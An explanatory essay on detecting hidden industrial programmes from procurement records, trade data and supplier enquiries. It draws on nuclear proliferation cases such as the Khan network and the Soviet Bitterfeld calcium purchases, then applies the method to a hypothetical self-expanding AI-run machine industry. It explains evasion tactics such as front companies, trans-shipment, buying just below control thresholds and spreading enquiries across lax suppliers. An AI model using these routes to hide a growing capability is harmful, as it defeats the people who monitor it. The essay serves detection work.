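# Detecting Hidden Industrial Growth from Procurement, Trade Data and Prices

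## What a hidden industry must buy, and which records show it

Procurement analysis is working out what an organisation is building from what it buys. Governments and inspectors use it against secret industrial programmes, because few programmes can make everything they need, and each purchase leaves paperwork with outsiders such as salesmen, bankers and customs officers. Most of the well-documented cases concern nuclear weapons. According to Albright, Brannan and Stricker, in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, most countries that have built these weapons depended heavily on equipment, materials and know-how from abroad. *Nuclear Black Markets* recounts that A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, saw as early as the 1970s that he could buy what he needed piece by piece from Western suppliers.

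### One vacuum pump

Chip factories, food packers and university laboratories all use vacuum pumps. So do gas centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning a uranium gas in fast rotors and cannot run without vacuum equipment. A product like a vacuum pump, with both ordinary industrial and weapons uses, is called a dual-use good.

A purchase starts with an enquiry, a request to a supplier for a price or specification before any order. The supplier's sales office keeps the enquiry, and usually nobody else sees it. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009), in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, describe a case from October 2006 in which a trading company that they suspected of buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme sent identical enquiries for pumps and repair kits to four sales agents of one large European manufacturer, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Five days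 later it sent the same enquiry to another agent. Each agent saw only one ordinary request. The repetition was obvious only at the manufacturer's export control office, which collected suspicious enquiries from all the agents. The office told the agents not to fill the orders and notified the authorities.

Without such an office, the trace might vanish. Under the US record-keeping rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Part 762*, a preliminary enquiry that the exporter turns down does not count as a negotiation, so the exporter need not keep a record of it unless a reasonably prudent exporter would expect the proposal to lead to a violation. An enquiry with a good cover story can therefore go unrecorded.

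If the supplier is interested, it replies with a quotation, which leaves a record with both the supplier and the buyer or the buyer's agent. In the late 1980s Iraq controlled a British firm called TDG that collected quotations for Iraqi state establishments and took a commission, usually 5 per cent, on each sale. The website exportcontrols.info describes a 1988 telex in which a member of a secret Iraqi rocket project thanked TDG for its quotation on X-ray welding equipment and asked for more information. The telex was private at the time. Outsiders can now read about such papers because Iraq later lost a war and had to make declarations to inspectors, and because British and German authorities investigated the companies.

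If the pump is on a control list, the supplier must apply to its own government for an export licence. In the European Union, the exporter must give the authorities complete information on the end-user, the country of destination and the end-use, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, has common guidelines that go further. Before approving a sale, a member government should obtain a statement from the end-user of what the goods are for and where they will be, and an assurance that they will not serve a nuclear explosive or a fuel plant outside international inspection. The guidelines appear in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The licence application is the most useful document in the chain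 for an analyst, but it exists only if the good is on a list or somebody is suspicious enough to apply.

The next records come from the contract and payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security says US exporters must keep the correspondence, contracts and financial records, and EU exporters must keep detailed records for five years. An official who knows which firm to visit can therefore reconstruct a sale long afterwards. Banks also hold records. Foreign trade is commonly paid for by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller on receiving documents that show shipment. Smugglers use the same instruments as everyone else and so leave a trail, according to an article from the Arms Control Association. Banks can see this trail, as can investigators with the power to compel them, but a trade analyst working from public sources cannot.

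At the border, the exporter or an agent files a customs declaration that includes a Harmonized System (HS) code, the number customs offices use to record a type of good. Vacuum pumps, for example, are 841410 in every country that uses the system. According to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, the system has more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit code. More than 200 countries and economies use it, and it covers over 98 per cent of merchandise trade.

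Who may read the declaration depends on the country. CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* reproduces the rule that makes American export declarations confidential. The Census Bureau compiles statistics from them, and agencies such as Customs and Border Protection use them for export control, but the public sees only totals. Elsewhere, a subscription may be enough to see records of individual companies. TradeInt's *Chile Import Data for Vacuum Pumps Under HS Code 841410*, a data vendor's sales page, lists by name companies in Chilean import records, so an analyst may be able to look up a particular buyer there.

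Delivery produces a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo, which names a shipper and a receiver and stays with the carrier and the freight agents. Once the pump is installed in a plant, the only direct evidence of its use is the plant itself. Suppliers sometimes learn more, as when TDG arranged for company staff to travel to Iraq to install equipment and train the operators. Pumps also break, so Pakistan's enrichment programme had to keep repairing and replacing its vacuum equipment. That is why the trading companies in the 2006 case were still asking for such goods in 2007 and 2008.

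### Control lists and customs codes

Governments do not try to license every pump. BMWET's *Dual-Use Items*, a page from the Austrian economy ministry, names four international groups that draw up control lists: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms. The EU builds its own list from theirs. The entries are technical. In the 2019 text from the IAEA, the main entry for vacuum pumps covers a pump only if it meets all three of these conditions:

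- an input throat of at least 380 mm
- a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres per second
- an ultimate vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals, which is less than a seven-millionth of atmospheric pressure

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) records later amendments to the list. A pump with a 370 mm throat falls outside the list's pump entry, whatever its other specifications. This spares food packers much paperwork, but it also lets a careful buyer avoid the control by choosing a pump below the size limit. Albright and colleagues note that the goods in suspicious enquiries are often not explicitly controlled.

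Catch-all controls are meant to close that gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted good when a weapons use is known or suspected. The EU version applies when the good has a critical end-use and the exporter knows about it. Some places, such as Flanders and Wallonia, require a licence as soon as there are grounds for suspecting such a use, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Either way, the control works only if someone at the supplier becomes suspicious, and buyers work hard to prevent that.

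Control lists and HS codes also don't match well. Export officials wrote the lists around technical performance, while the HS exists for tariffs and statistics. Nelson (2021), in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning*, writes that one controlled good could fall under many HS codes and that one code could cover several controlled goods. HS descriptions rarely include specifications, so in the trade figures for 841410 a centrifuge plant's pump and a cheese packer's pump differ only in price.

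### False names and detours

The records described so far all contain a name and a place, and a hidden programme will falsify both. It can buy through a front company, a firm whose stated business hides the real buyer. Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that companies in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere had bought equipment for his programme and passed it on for commissions of 15 to 25 per cent of the original price. A procurement network consists of such firms and the middlemen, workshops and shippers around them.

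Trans-shipment means sending goods through a third country, often to hide the destination. In 1989 Iraq received 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that it wanted for centrifuge rotors. An Austrian firm made the steel and sold it to a Pakistani middleman based in Britain. The papers apparently listed it as "tool steel". It went by ship from Antwerp to Dubai, then by road to Iraq. According to a former inspector cited by exportcontrols.info, the Austrian firm wrongly believed that the middleman was buying for Pakistan.

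A similar American case came twenty years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Indicted for Alleged Efforts to Supply Iran with U.S.-Materials* describes 2012 charges against an Iranian and a Chinese resident accused of seeking vacuum pumps and other centrifuge goods. The release stresses that the charges are allegations. In one alleged transaction, a conspirator ordered nickel alloy from a US company in the name of a Chinese purchaser. The company shipped it to Hong Kong, and it went on from there to Iran. If the account is right, the company's records showed a real order, payment and shipment, but no mention of Iran. Analysts can sometimes detect such a detour by comparing one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports, a method known as mirror statistics.

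### Signal against ordinary trade

A programme is visible when its purchases stand out from ordinary trade in the same good. Let q be what the programme spends on a good in a year, Q the ordinary yearly trade in whatever category the analyst can observe, and v the fraction by which Q normally changes from one year to the next. The ratio q/(vQ) roughly compares the programme's purchases with the normal variation in trade. If it is well below 1, the purchases can't be distinguished from that variation, and if it is well above 1, they should be noticeable.

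World trade in vacuum pumps was $6 billion in 2023, up from $5.64 billion the year before, according to *Vacuum pumps*, a page on the trade-data site OEC. One year's change is a poor estimate of v, but it gives the order of magnitude. A programme that bought $10 million of pumps would account for about a thirty-sixth of that rise, which is too little to detect in the world total.

National totals are more promising, at least for small countries. The import figures below come from TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* (2024), and the last column is calculated by division.

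| Importer | Vacuum-pump imports, 2023 | Rise from one extra $1 million order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | $1,279 million | 0.08% |
| United States | $898 million | 0.11% |
| United Arab Emirates | $29 million | 3.4% |
| Pakistan | $2.4 million | 41% |

The same order would stand out in Pakistan's statistics, look modest in the Emirates' and go unnoticed in China's. This gives a Pakistani buyer a good reason to work through Dubai, apart from export licences. The figures are also uncertain. OEC puts China's 2023 imports of the same good at $1.19 billion, nearly $90 million below TrendEconomy's number. That difference is more than thirty times Pakistan's total recorded imports of the good.

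The ratio also improves in a narrower category, because a specific good has a smaller Q. Controlled goods tend to be sophisticated, and Nelson expects them to show up through higher unit values, lower quantities and particular trading partners. In the extreme case, one message is enough. According to the 2012 indictment, the Iranian defendant asked an undercover US agent for a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, and specified that it was for analysing the isotopes in gaseous uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment centrifuges use that gas, so there are very few innocent reasons to want such an instrument.

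Vacuum pumps are harder to screen, and few of the enquiries about them are illicit. Albright and colleagues report an estimate that smuggling networks sent less than 0.1 per cent of the enquiries that reached the European manufacturer. Suppose the true figure is one in a thousand, and a screening rule catches every illicit enquiry while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 enquiries it flags 100 illicit and 999 honest, so about ten in eleven of the alarms are false. The manufacturer got round this by checking details that can be unusual even when the pump is ordinary: who was asking, whether the enquiry named an end-user, which sales offices had received it and how often.

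But only the manufacturer could see that pattern. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how the agency's analysts compare a state's declarations about its nuclear activities with national statistics and the UN's Comtrade database. They regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts, and check items such as lasers and carbon fibre case by case. They can question the state and, within its safeguards agreement, send inspectors. A sales office has no such powers, but it hears of a purchase before an order is placed. Trade statistics appear much later. TrendEconomy's tables, dated November 2024, still had no 2023 figures for South Korea, which had taken 6.3 per cent of world vacuum-pump imports in 2022.

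Delays like that matter much more if the hidden programme grows by itself. A machine industry consists of factories run by AI and robots that make more factories and robots. People disagree about how fast one could grow, but its growth would compound. Suppose its doubling time, the time it takes to double its stock of machines, is one year, and that nobody can stop it beyond a certain size. Detecting it at an eighth of that size gives three years of warning, and detecting it at half that size gives one. Its demand for metals, chips and energy would grow too, which helps the analyst, although outsiders see only the inputs that it does not make for itself. The share of inputs by mass that it does make is its closure, and the higher the closure, the larger the industry can get before its purchases stand out. Waiting for cleaner figures uses up warning time. If a table comes out ten months after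 the year it describes, most of another doubling has passed before anyone can read it.

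## Choosing which goods to watch

No analyst can follow everything a hidden programme buys, so the work starts with picking a few goods and collecting every record of them. The ratio q/(vQ) already favours goods with little ordinary trade. Four tests together make a good indicator:

- The programme needs the good, preferably in fixed proportion to its output, so that an analyst can work out the programme's size from the quantity.
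- Ordinary users need little of it.
- Few firms make it, which leaves few order books to check.
- Substitutes are hard to find. Otherwise the programme can switch, and the purchases stop while the work goes on.

Hardly any goods do well on all four criteria. Steel, for example, is necessary and hard to replace, but it has too many ordinary uses to be a good indicator. The calcium metal that the Soviet Union ordered from East Germany for its first bomb programme came close.

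### Calcium metal from Bitterfeld

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which comes from a reactor, and the early reactors ran on uranium metal. Making the metal requires removing the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound, which calcium can do. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, which left by truck every afternoon with Soviet labels. He wrongly thought the calcium was a "slowing agent" for atomic explosives.

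In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt recounts how the intelligence section of the American bomb project, where he worked, followed up the tip. His colleagues knew that the German firm Auergesellschaft had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war, and that its uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, was now working for the Soviets. They asked their people in Germany how much calcium the plant was to make, how pure it had to be, where it was going, and what ordinary German industry used calcium for. By mid-January 1947 they had learned that the Soviets required 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant had to distil it.

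In the United States only two firms made calcium metal, and non-atomic customers took three to five tons a year. The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, at least seventy times as much. (Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, gives three to five tons as total American output. That is probably a slip, since Lowenhaupt reports that one of the two firms sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.)

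The German figures were less clear-cut. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium for Osram and Philips, which used it to remove the last oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes. It had also made some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, and the navy and air force had bought calcium hydride to inflate balloons. Someone who saw only the tonnage might have thought the Soviet order was a recovery of this earlier trade.

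The purity the Soviets required ruled out an ordinary industrial use for the calcium. Frank Spedding, the metallurgist whom the Americans consulted, explained that boron and a few other elements absorb neutrons, so even minute amounts in the calcium would end up in the uranium and stop the chain reaction. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, a purity that no maker of radio tubes or bearings would pay for. The British also surveyed non-atomic uses of calcium, in Britain and on the continent, to make sure that it was not a false lead. In late 1947 Spedding analysed samples from Bitterfeld and found that they met American atomic standards.

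The Soviets also had few other sources of calcium. Union Carbide's files contained a translated 1938 Soviet paper about founding a calcium industry, and the analysts reasoned that the war would have interrupted any such plans. Production was therefore concentrated in one East German plant, where a British intelligence agent supplied monthly shipment figures box by box.

Calcium's greatest weakness as an indicator was that magnesium could replace it. The American programme normally used magnesium because it was cheaper. *Effect of oxygen containing compounds in uranium tetrafluoride* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes magnesium as the universal choice at plant scale today, with calcium preferred for batches of a few kilograms. The analysts worried that the Soviets would switch, and they chased reports of suitable furnaces in Germany and North Korea. Lowenhaupt thinks they spent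 far too much effort on this, but the worry was reasonable, because a switch would have ended the calcium record without slowing the programme.

A few years later, quantity and specification were again useful clues. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that in 1952 and 1953 the CIA found a Soviet office in Berlin buying several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. At least one shipment went by air to a Moscow warehouse that served the atomic programme. The only atomic use that fitted the mesh was as a porous barrier for separating uranium isotopes.

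### Tracing the shipments to Elektrostal

The analysts next needed to know where the calcium went, but their reports gave several destinations. The first informant's boxes were labelled Zaporozhe, a city on the Dnieper that turned out to be receiving equipment from a dismantled magnesium plant. Later reports mentioned Leningrad, Kiev, Magnitogorsk and Dzerzhinsk.

They settled on Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow, because several unrelated pieces of evidence pointed to it. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had taken there for a job interview, fled to the West and reported that Riehl was processing uranium there "on a production scale". Riehl's former secretary had received a letter from him postmarked Elektrostal. An older British report recorded three carloads of uranium ore on their way there from Czechoslovakia. A source with access to Bitterfeld's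 files brought out the papers for three rail cars of calcium, consigned on 26 July 1947 to a post box at Elektrostal. Carloads of both ore and calcium meant a factory, since a laboratory would have needed much less.

The addresses later became less informative. By 1950 the shipments were addressed only to a number in Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border. A returning prisoner of war explained that the number belonged to a labour battalion that moved atomic goods between trains there. An analyst with only trade statistics would have learned very little of this, because almost all of it came from company files, private letters and people who had been inside.

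### From calcium to uranium

By mid-1949 the analysts put the Soviet stockpile of distilled calcium at 680 tons, which they thought could easily have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The chemistry allows a check. The reaction with uranium fluoride is

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Two calcium atoms weigh about 80 atomic units and free one uranium atom weighing 238, so a ton of calcium can yield at most 2.97 tons of uranium. Plants add more calcium than the reaction requires and don't recover all the uranium. If e is the excess calcium as a fraction of the amount required and r is the fraction of uranium recovered, the 680 tons of calcium yield 680 × 2.97 × r / (1 + e) tons of uranium.

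Published laboratory reports differ in how much excess reagent they used and how much metal they recovered, so an estimate of output based on reagent purchases should be a range.

| Case | Excess calcium | Recovery | Uranium from 680 tons of calcium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical limit | 0% | 100% | 2,020 tons |
| Los Alamos batches | 25% | 99% | 1,600 tons |
| Bhabha batches | 50% | 90% | 1,210 tons |

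The conversion behind the intelligence figure of 1,500 tons was sound, as the figure is towards the top of the realistic range. It corresponds to 25 per cent excess calcium and a recovery of 93 per cent, a little below the 95 to 97 per cent that Gupta and colleagues cite for good feed material. Riehl's wartime method started from uranium oxide, but reducing uranium dioxide also takes two calcium atoms per uranium atom, so the maximum output of uranium would be the same.

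### Why the estimates were still wrong

A second estimate, based on ore, put Soviet uranium metal at 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. The estimate from calcium was well above 850 tons even for the least efficient process in the table, so either one estimate was wrong or the Soviets were stockpiling calcium. The analysts trusted the ore estimate. A June 1947 report had already interpreted the calcium orders as a sign of two plutonium reactors totalling 500 megawatts, but it said the known ore could not support a project of that size and concluded that the programme was going badly.

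The ore estimate rested on prewar geological surveys. Steury writes that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. He suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, may have distrusted covert sources. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, calls it hubris. Either way, they trusted an inference about a closed country's geology over a count of boxes, even though a programme short of ore would have had little reason to order nearly twice the calcium it could use.

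They also missed a hint about growth. In the winter of 1946–47, Bitterfeld's engineers drew up plans for a calcium plant inside the Soviet Union. Its feed unit was to handle 15 tons of calcium chloride a day, "with the possibility of being doubled". The plant would have supported 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month, or 100 to 120 if doubled. Lowenhaupt says nobody in 1949 guessed that this was the clue to follow for the long term. By the mid-1950s, Soviet reactors had reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts in total.

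American analysts had more trouble identifying the type of reactor. A State Department note on the estimate of 1 July 1949 reports definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of the two materials that could slow neutrons in such a reactor, but not even low-grade rumours of the other, reactor-grade graphite. With heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have had a bomb before mid-1951. Their first production reactor used graphite. The calcium specification pointed to this, because it was strict enough for a graphite reactor and a heavy-water reactor would have tolerated many more impurities. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody drew this conclusion. His explanation is that the Americans put their purest uranium into both types and assumed that the Soviets might do the same.

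The estimates gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 as the more likely one. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives the same two dates and adds that the slow pace of the work had alarmed the top Soviet leadership in mid-1947. The test took place on 29 August 1949. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA's estimating office still repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper it issued three days before President Truman announced the test.

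The analysts' mistake seems to have been their starting date, rather than their use of American experience as a timetable, which Steury blames. The first American reactor ran in December 1942 and the first American bomb exploded in July 1945, a little over 31 months later. Counting the same interval from June 1947, when the analysts thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, gives January 1950, the earliest date in that month's report. But the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Counting from then gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the real test, though a single match could be luck.

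The purchase records contained a clue to the right starting date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits copied from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with realistic ones. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to measurements on a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction, although the Soviets had a working reactor by then.

Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped between July 1948 and August 1949, probably because the Soviet Union's own distillation plant had started up. The West therefore lost its best indicator in the last year before the test. An analyst who took falling purchases as a sign of failure would have been wrong, because the programme was close to success.

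### A watch list for a machine industry

A machine industry would buy a much wider range of goods than a bomb programme, and most of those goods have large ordinary markets. Suppose a hidden factory complex makes 100,000 six-jointed robots a year, each containing 300 kilograms of steel, 10 kilograms of copper, 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, 50 bearings, 6 speed reducers and one advanced processor. The complex also adds 3,000 computer-controlled machine tools and five large transformers each year. These quantities are illustrative guesses. The world totals are round figures for the mid-2020s, and those for processors, reducers, controls and transformers are little better than order-of-magnitude estimates.

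| Good | Main makers | World output a year | Hidden factory's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision speed reducers | about five | 3 million | 20% |
| AI processors | three or four chip manufacturers | 10 million | 1% |
| Machine-tool controls | four, plus several Chinese firms | 300,000 | 1% |
| Large transformers | a few dozen | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| Rare-earth magnets | dozens, mostly Chinese | 250,000 tonnes | 0.1% |
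| Bearings of all kinds | six or seven large groups, many small firms | over 10 billion | under 0.05% |
| Refined copper | many | 27 million tonnes | 0.004% |
| Crude steel | many | 1.9 billion tonnes | 0.002% |

None of these goods comes close to calcium, for which one buyer wanted seventy times as much as American industry used. If ordinary demand varies by 5 per cent a year, q/(vQ) is above 1 only for speed reducers.

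**Speed reducers** are compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a robot's joint. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, which at six joints each makes roughly 3 million reducers. Nabtesco in Japan leads in reducers for heavy joints, and Harmonic Drive Systems in Japan and Leaderdrive in China lead in those for light joints. Reducers are the best indicator on the list, but some walking robots already use simpler, less precise planetary gears with stronger motors. Makers of humanoid robots are also ordering more reducers each year, which makes a hidden buyer's orders harder to spot.

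**Advanced chips** do very well on need, makers and substitutes, but less well on ordinary use, because data centres buy them by the million. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in volume, with China's SMIC some way behind, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory that AI processors use. If the machine industry made its own chips, the good to watch would be the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells these machines. It delivers roughly 40 to 50 a year, its own engineers install and service them, and the programme would find no substitute on the market. They pass all four tests, provided the industry needs chips that fine.

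**Machine-tool controls**, the computers that steer lathes and milling machines, are worth watching through their suppliers but hardly at all through statistics. Fanuc, Siemens, Mitsubishi Electric and Heidenhain dominate outside China, and Chinese firms sell cheaper ones. An extra 3,000 controls would not show up in world figures, but a sales office would notice that many going to an unfamiliar customer. Some Japanese machine-tool builders also fit sensors that lock a machine if somebody moves it without permission, so the maker may hear about a diversion after the sale.

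**Large transformers** can give early warning because buyers have lately waited two to four years for delivery, so the order comes long before the factory draws any power. Each one is built to order, so a buyer can't get one anonymously from stock, and moving one takes special vehicles. Grids and data centres also order many of them, so an order matters most when it comes from a place with no known reason for it. A careful builder could avoid ordering one by using many small transformers or generating power on site.

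**Rare-earth magnets** go into nearly every compact, powerful motor. Motors without them exist but are heavier. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets and has required export licences for several types containing heavy rare earths since April 2025, so Chinese officials know a lot about foreign buyers. For everyone else, the much larger demand from electric cars and wind turbines hides the industry's 300 tonnes. Magnets won't be a useful indicator until the industry is perhaps ten or a hundred times larger.

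**Precision bearings** are also a poor choice, because the large makers, including SKF, Schaeffler and NSK, sell to almost every industry. Only a narrow category might qualify, such as the thin crossed-roller bearings in robot joints, and an analyst who can see those orders can probably see the reducer orders as well.

**Ordinary steel and copper** are useless for detecting a complex of this size. It would have to make 27 million robots a year to use even 1 per cent of the world's copper, and more than 60 million to use 1 per cent of its steel. Its purchases might then show up in prices, but too late to be much use as an early warning.

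A short watch list would therefore start with speed reducers and lithography machines, followed by controls and AI processors where suppliers share their order books, and transformers in unusual locations. The weakness of this list, as with calcium at Bitterfeld, is that the buyer can learn to make everything on it except perhaps the lithography machines. A factory full of machine tools is well placed to cut its own gears, and the more it makes for itself (its closure), the less it buys.

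A programme that makes its own parts still has to get the machines to make them. To make reducers, for example, it needs gear-grinding machines, which come from a few specialist firms in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Japan, along with some in China. At Bitterfeld, the Soviets had ordered the plans for their own calcium plant by March 1947, about fifteen months before distillation there stopped. The distillery also depended on vacuum pumps from Pfeiffer, a firm in the American zone of Germany, and the Americans blocked those shipments once they learned of the bottleneck. Lowenhaupt could not say how much that delayed the Soviets. The plans were more valuable to an analyst because they gave over a year's notice that the calcium purchases would end.

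## Collecting suppliers' reports of suspicious enquiries

Trucks were already taking the Bitterfeld calcium away when the Americans first heard about it. A supplier that reports an enquiry can give notice before there is an order. If the supplier turns the buyer down, there is no contract, payment or customs declaration, so the enquiry may be the only sign that anybody wanted the goods.

Enquiries are also harder to falsify than later paperwork in one respect. A buyer can invent a company name and an end-use, but has to describe the goods correctly or risk getting the wrong ones. A request for repair kits for a particular pump model, for example, suggests that the buyer already has pumps of that model, and the manufacturer can look up whether it ever sold any in that country.

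### Why suppliers rarely report

Nobody knows what fraction of illicit enquiries suppliers report. Albright and colleagues write that the number of nuclear procurement operations is itself unknown, so there is no total to compare the reports with. Still, there are good reasons to think the fraction is small.

Often no law requires suppliers to report a suspicious enquiry. Daniel Salisbury of King's College London points out in the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* that governments may not hear in advance about sales of unlisted goods. A UN panel investigated breaches of the sanctions on Iran for a 2013 report, and all of its nuclear-related cases involved at least some goods that the main sanctions resolution did not list. A salesman who finds an enquiry odd can legally ignore it, which takes no time.

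Salisbury expects firms to hesitate to report suspicious enquiries because they fear prosecution, even over enquiries they never filled, and because the details are commercially sensitive. Many of the firms that smugglers target are also small. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82 per cent put the cost of compliance at 1 to 10 per cent of revenue, and another 12 per cent put it higher. These figures are the firms' own impressions, but a firm that thinks it already spends that much is unlikely to volunteer to spend more.

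### The barrage of October 2006

The European vacuum manufacturer avoided most of these problems because it collected enquiries only from its own subsidiaries and sales agents. A second trading company, based in Dubai, also sent enquiries. Albright and colleagues call it Trading Company B, and they call the one described earlier Trading Company A. Between them, the two firms sent out two different lists of vacuum pumps and repair kits.

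| Date (2006) | Sender | Goods | Sales offices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 October | A | First list | Four, in Germany, the Netherlands and France |
| 14 October | A | Second list | One in Germany |
| 16 October | B | Second list | One in Germany, one in Singapore |
| 19 October | A | First list | One more in Europe |
| About 1 November | A | Second list | One in Germany |

That makes nine messages in under three weeks, although a diagram in the same account shows one fewer office for the first list. The messages from Company B are the most informative. Company B wrote under a different name and from a different country, so a search for Company A's name would have missed it. But it asked for the same set of pumps and kits two days after Company A did, which suggests that both were buying for the same customer. Buyers can change a company name quickly (Salisbury mentions an American indictment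 that listed 13 company names for a Chinese missile supplier), but it's harder to change what the plant needs.

The office could compare enquiries only within one company. Albright and colleagues think such buyers expect most enquiries to fail and so write to as many manufacturers and agents as possible. Rival pump makers may therefore have received the same two lists, and the office could not have known.

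### The chance of at least one report

If each enquiry has an independent chance p of producing a report, the chance of at least one report from n enquiries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that an enquiry is reported, is 1 per cent, which is a guess. With 300 enquiries, the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent. With only the nine messages of 2006, the chance of at least one report would have been about 9 per cent.

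The same formula gives the buyer's chance of success. If each sales office has a 10 per cent chance of selling, messaging nine offices gives a 61 per cent chance of at least one sale. Messaging many offices at once is a sensible way to buy as long as firms are more likely to sell than to report.

The 95 per cent figure also assumes that enquiries go to suppliers at random, and they probably don't. Suppose one supplier in eleven is alert and reports a tenth of illicit enquiries, while the other ten are lax and report one in a thousand. The average reporting rate is still 1 per cent. But buyers will go back to the firms that answer them, and those are mostly lax. If all 300 enquiries go to lax suppliers, the chance of at least one report falls to 26 per cent.

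Repeat enquiries to the same firm cause a similar problem even if the buyer does not know which firms are lax. Suppose one supplier in a hundred reports every illicit enquiry and the rest report none. If the buyer sends ten enquiries to each of 30 suppliers, there are only 30 independent chances of a report, and the probability of at least one is again 26 per cent. With 30 enquiries to each of ten suppliers, it is under 10 per cent.

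An analyst also learns almost nothing from a single report of a Dubai trading company asking for pumps, since most such companies are honest. It is optimistic to assume that someone will notice a pattern after three reports reach the same office.

| Where the 300 enquiries and the reports go | At least one report | At least three reports at one office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers at random, all reports to one office | 95% | 58% |
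| Suppliers at random, reports split evenly among five offices that don't share them | 95% | 11% |
| Lax suppliers only, all reports to one office | 26% | 0.4% |

Somebody then has to connect the three reports. If the office receives 1,000 reports a year, it has about 500,000 pairs to compare. If two unrelated reports have a one in a thousand chance of involving the same type of good and the same country, matching on those two details would produce about 500 false matches a year. Two unrelated reports might list the same models and quantities only one time in a million, which would produce a false match about every two years. So a report is much more useful if the firm passes on the whole enquiry instead of a summary.

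Raising the reporting rate helps far more than waiting for more enquiries. If suppliers had reported half of the enquiries they received, nine messages would have given a 91 per cent chance of three or more reports. At a reporting rate of 1 per cent, the same probability takes more than 500 enquiries. This supports Salisbury's advice to start with the few firms that make what he calls choke-point items, goods that a secret programme would struggle to make for itself. A low reporting rate also delays warning. At 1 per cent, a programme that sends 300 enquiries a year would produce its third report after a year on average, and by then a machine industry with a doubling time of one year would be twice as large.

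None of this arithmetic covers goods that a programme makes at home, since it never has to ask a supplier for them.

### The IAEA's work with suppliers

The vacuum manufacturer's method would be more powerful if somebody applied it across companies and countries. The IAEA began trying this after December 2003, when the world learned of Libya's secret weapons programme, which the Khan network had supplied. In November 2004 the agency set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the unit at the time, explains the reasoning behind it in *Unfair Trade*. Inspectors had concentrated on nuclear sites and then on whole states, but the Khan network worked across borders and involved private middlemen. The agency had picked up weak signs of Libya's programme earlier but had not known whether they were important.

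In 2006 the unit began asking suppliers, mostly through their governments, about exports that governments had refused and enquiries that companies had received but not filled. By the end of 2007 the agency had contacted some 20 states, and several were providing this information. The unit combines these reports to look for unidentified networks and to help the agency's staff evaluate each state's nuclear activities. It also keeps the reports for the long term, so an enquiry that seemed unimportant when it arrived can still be matched with a later one.

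The agency needs suppliers' reports because states' own declarations have gaps. Under the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, states must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. But Tarvainen points out that a government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones, and a government running a secret programme will not declare it.

Member states have never required this reporting, and they could not agree even on a general request for it. The agency's staff proposed to Committee 25, a committee of its governing board, that the board ask all member states to voluntarily report enquiries, refused exports and exports of certain equipment. The committee adopted no specific recommendations, so the agency had to keep approaching states one at a time. In 2009 it still did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the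 Nuclear Suppliers Group send each other.

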